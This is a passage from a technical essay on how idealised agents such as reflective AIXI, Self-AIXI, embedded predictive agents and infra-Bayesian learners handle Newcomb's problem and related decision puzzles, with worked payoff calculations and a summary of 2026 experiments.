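$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2}.$$

The probability that $E$ prints 1 is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The whole agent therefore consists of a single question to the oracle, and an environment can contain it without infinite regress.

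Leike and colleagues do the same for agents that learn. Their agent gives some weight to every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute, and such a program can also compute the agent's own best policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that the agent's environments can therefore contain other Bayesian agents that are just as powerful, whereas AIXI's environments can't.

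Wyeth and Hutter call an agent of this kind reflective AIXI and think highly of it. Because a limit-computable oracle exists, an algorithm can approximate the agent by continually improving its answer. No one has shown this for AIXI's exact choices. In their view, the agent's main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

### Changing the action but not the policy

A reflective agent can represent a perfect Predictor of itself. The Predictor works out what the agent's policy outputs in the present situation and fills the box if the output is "one box". We can call a program that contains this Predictor a policy-reading program. In such a program, the forecast and the action both come from the agent's policy, a common cause that AIXI's programs lack.

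Suppose the agent is certain that this program is true. Fallenstein and colleagues give their agents a causal decision rule. To evaluate an action, the agent replaces the output of its own decision-making component with that action and leaves the rest of the world alone. The next calculation, like those for the other agents below, is this report's own. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy outputs "one box". Replacing the output doesn't change what the Predictor has worked out, so

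$$V(\text{one box})=Mq,\qquad V(\text{two boxes})=Mq+K.$$

Two-boxing is worth $K$ more than one-boxing for every value of $q$. If one-boxing is action 1, $E$ prints 1 with probability about 0.4995, the oracle answers no, and the agent takes both boxes. So $q$ is 0, the opaque box is empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

Everything this agent believes is true. It knows that the Predictor is perfect and that the box is empty, and it knows how the forecast came about. In 2014, the two-boxing side thought that an agent better than AIXI would recognise the common cause of the forecast and the choice. This agent recognises it and still loses the million, so a missing self-model can't be the whole explanation.

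An action-reading program of the matching kind would lead the same agent to one-box. The next table compares what the two programs predict.

| Policy's real output | Action considered | Policy-reading program | Matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

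The programs agree about the action that the agent's policy really outputs and disagree about the other action. Fallenstein and colleagues require only that the agent's model match the real world when given the agent's real action. Both programs do this if the policy doesn't randomise, so the requirement doesn't determine which one the agent should use.

Reflective AIXI gives some weight to both. In a final choice, a policy-reading program acts like an always-full program if the policy one-boxes and like an always-empty program if it two-boxes. Neither kind of program affects the comparison between one-boxing and two-boxing, so the agent still one-boxes only if $a-b$ exceeds 0.001. Reflective AIXI uses the same decision rule as AIXI, so if it one-boxes, that is because its simplicity weighting favours a matching program.

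Self-prediction also weakens the evidence from past rounds. A policy-reading program can compute each of the agent's choices, so it doesn't need the extra bits that fixed-content programs use to predict AIXI's choices. If the policy-reading program is 40 bits shorter than the matching program, it keeps that advantage no matter how many rounds are played, whereas AIXI would overcome a 40-bit penalty after 31 rounds of patternless choices. But the policy-reading program also has to describe the agent's policy. If that makes it longer than the matching program, enough experience could still lead the agent to one-box.

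### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI that learns to predict its own actions. It has a mixture $\xi$ of environments, like AIXI, and a separate mixture $\zeta$ of policies, which it updates on what it has done so far. AIXI assumes that it will choose optimally in every later cycle. Self-AIXI instead assumes that it will go on behaving as $\zeta$ predicts, and looks for the best action now:

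$$a_k=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

Here $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and then following $\zeta$. The chosen action is at least as good as the behaviour $\zeta$ predicts, and $\zeta$ learns from that action, so the next choice starts from a better prediction.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's in the long run. The proof assumes that the policy mixture includes Self-AIXI's own policy and that the agent meets a technical condition, which they conjecture holds. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a self-predictive agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

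When the Newcomb choice is the agent's last action, it has no later behaviour to predict, so $\zeta$ drops out of the formula and Self-AIXI chooses as AIXI would. As Wyeth and Hutter note, Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent. It could therefore be 99.9% sure that it is about to take both boxes without learning anything about what the Predictor did. If it one-boxes, it again does so because the matching programs are weighted by simplicity.

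When more rounds remain, self-prediction can make the agent less willing to experiment. Suppose $m$ rounds are left, the matching programs have share $a$, and the always-empty programs have the rest. Self-AIXI expects to keep two-boxing unless it finds a full box, in which case it thinks it will switch to one-boxing for good with probability $s$. Trying one box now is worthwhile when

$$a\big[M+s(M-K)(m-1)\big]>K.$$

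| Chance $s$ of switching after a full box | Tolerated penalty with a million rounds left |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29.9 bits |
| 1% | 23.3 bits |
| 0% | 9.96 bits |

The top row is the same as for AIXI. In the bottom row, Self-AIXI expects to ignore what it learns, so the experiment is worth no more than one round's winnings. The convergence theorem covers only the long run, so it doesn't rule out such differences early on.

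### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues (November 2025) drop the assumption that agent and environment are independent. Their agent's hypotheses are universes that contain the agent. Like joint AIXI, it predicts its own actions and treats the one it is considering as evidence about the rest of the universe. Reflective oracles also let it include the real universe, itself included, among its hypotheses, which joint AIXI cannot do.

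Their main example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies of an agent each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs match Newcomb's problem if each copy can either give the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. The other copy's gift then corresponds to the full box. In standard game theory, each copy should take the $1,000, because this pays more whatever the other does. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it expects $1,000,000 from giving and $1,000 from taking, and it gives. It would one-box for the same reason if the Predictor ran a copy of it.

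These choices rest on a different notion of a best response. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can do better by changing strategy while everyone else's strategy stays the same. When an embedded agent considers a different choice, however, it also changes its expectations of what the others will do. Meulemans and colleagues use the term "subjective embedded equilibrium" for a situation in which every agent's policy is a best response in this sense, given its own beliefs about the universe. They prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if the agents' hypotheses include the real universe.

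In a subjective equilibrium, an agent stuck two-boxing can be playing a best response to its mistaken beliefs about one-boxing. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium that uses the real similarities between agents, but their convergence result is for the subjective version.

There is reason to expect that the agent will believe in a link between itself and others, because a universe with similar agents in it has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents. For example, if describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of the same size takes about 2,000, while describing two copies takes 1,000 plus a short instruction to run the same program again. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always implies some mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, meaning that knowing one gives you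 some information about the other.

The theorem isn't quite enough to guarantee one-boxing, because it is about the policy and the environment as a whole, not this particular choice. If the agent is equally likely to make either choice, one-boxing needs less than a millionth of a bit of mutual information between the choice and the content of the box. But even a large amount wouldn't guarantee one-boxing, because a Predictor that is always wrong provides as much mutual information as one that is always right.

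In this proposal, the simplicity weighting can make the agent believe that its choice and the forecast are correlated. The changed decision rule, which is evidential, then makes it one-box because of that belief. A causal agent with the same beliefs would take both boxes.

### The infra-Bayesian answer

Reflective oracles give the agent an exact model of itself, whereas infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop, is meant for agents that don't have one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy says that an agent that reflects on itself can't have a perfect model of itself. The true description of the world includes the agent, so it may not be among the agent's hypotheses.

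An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might specify only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. This is true of a coin that lands heads 47% of the time, but it leaves the exact figure open. The agent judges each policy by the distribution in the set under which that policy does worst.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* represents these problems with a rule that assigns each policy a set of distributions, each of which may sum to less than 1. We can encode a perfect Predictor with two incomplete environments. In one, the box is full and the history continues only if the agent one-boxes, while in the other, the box is empty and the history continues only if the agent two-boxes. The agent tries to minimise its worst-case expected loss, meaning the shortfall of its payoff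 from $1,001,000. Missing probability adds no loss.

| Policy | Loss if the box is full | Loss if the box is empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000 | $0 (history stops) | $1,000 |
| Two-box | $0 (history stops) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The agent therefore one-boxes. These environments closely resemble the stopping programs in AIXI's prior, but this agent treats silence as the best possible outcome, whereas AIXI treats it as the worst. Because this agent considers only the worst case, it ignores the cases where a wrong forecast leads to silence. Another version of the encoding has the same effect by sending the agent to a state of unlimited reward, called Nirvana, whenever the forecast is wrong.

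A critic of the Nirvana version objected that it is just an evidential agent that gives no credence to wrong forecasts. A defender agreed that the two behave identically in Newcomb's problem, but pointed out that they differ in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, the predictor pays the agent, say, $10,000, but only if the predictor forecast that the agent would pay on tails. An evidential agent that has seen tails refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average.

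The infra-Bayesian agent pays. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* explains that the agent's update rule keeps track of the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out, so the agent doesn't abandon a plan that was best at the start. The same rule should also let it take only the transparent box after seeing a million dollars inside, if the Predictor fills that box only for agents that would do so.

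The agent one-boxes here because its changed decision rule compares whole policies, and the forecast changes with the policy. The simplicity weighting isn't the cause. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asks why ordinary Bayesian beliefs combined with updateless decision theory, which also compares policies, wouldn't give the same benefit. The reply is that infra-Bayesianism's main advantage is instead in situations where the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

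The weighting matters again if the agent isn't sure that it faces a Predictor. Suppose it averages over hypotheses, giving a share $a$ of the weight to the Newcomb hypothesis and the rest to hypotheses in which the content of the box is fixed. One-boxing is then better by $Ma-K$, so the agent one-boxes only if $a$ exceeds 0.001, just as for AIXI.

### The 2026 experiments

The first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent dates from May 2026. In its Newcomb test, the agent compares policies that one-box with different probabilities $p$. A Predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

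$$g=p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha).$$

With prizes of $10 and $1, a policy earns $10g+(1-p)$ on average. Always one-boxing earns $10(2\alpha-1)-1$ more than never one-boxing. This difference is zero at the 55% accuracy threshold, where every policy earns $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each accuracy.

The worst-case rule doesn't affect the result of this test, because nothing is uncertain and each policy has a single expected reward. The agent one-boxes because its programmers gave it a formula in which the forecast depends on the policy. The paper grants that an evidential agent would also one-box, but says that the evidential agent gets the causal structure wrong. It also reports optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game, some versions of which require the agent to randomise.

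The other experiments use slot machines. When the programmers gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four settings. In another test, one machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process picks new values at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the machine with the better worst case, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose the other machine. According to the paper, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same machine as the infra-Bayesian agent.

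The test with a hidden risk of losing 1,000 included Bayesian agents with good and bad priors. When most worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that knew this did exactly as well as the cautious infra-Bayesian agent, with a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian agent that thought risky worlds were rare had a rate of 65%, and Thompson sampling barely lowered it. In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore outperformed only a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior.

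According to the paper, the implementation handles only a finite number of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and the agent's guaranteed bound on regret still grows in proportion to time. The agent also can't yet plan over several steps, so it can't play the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.
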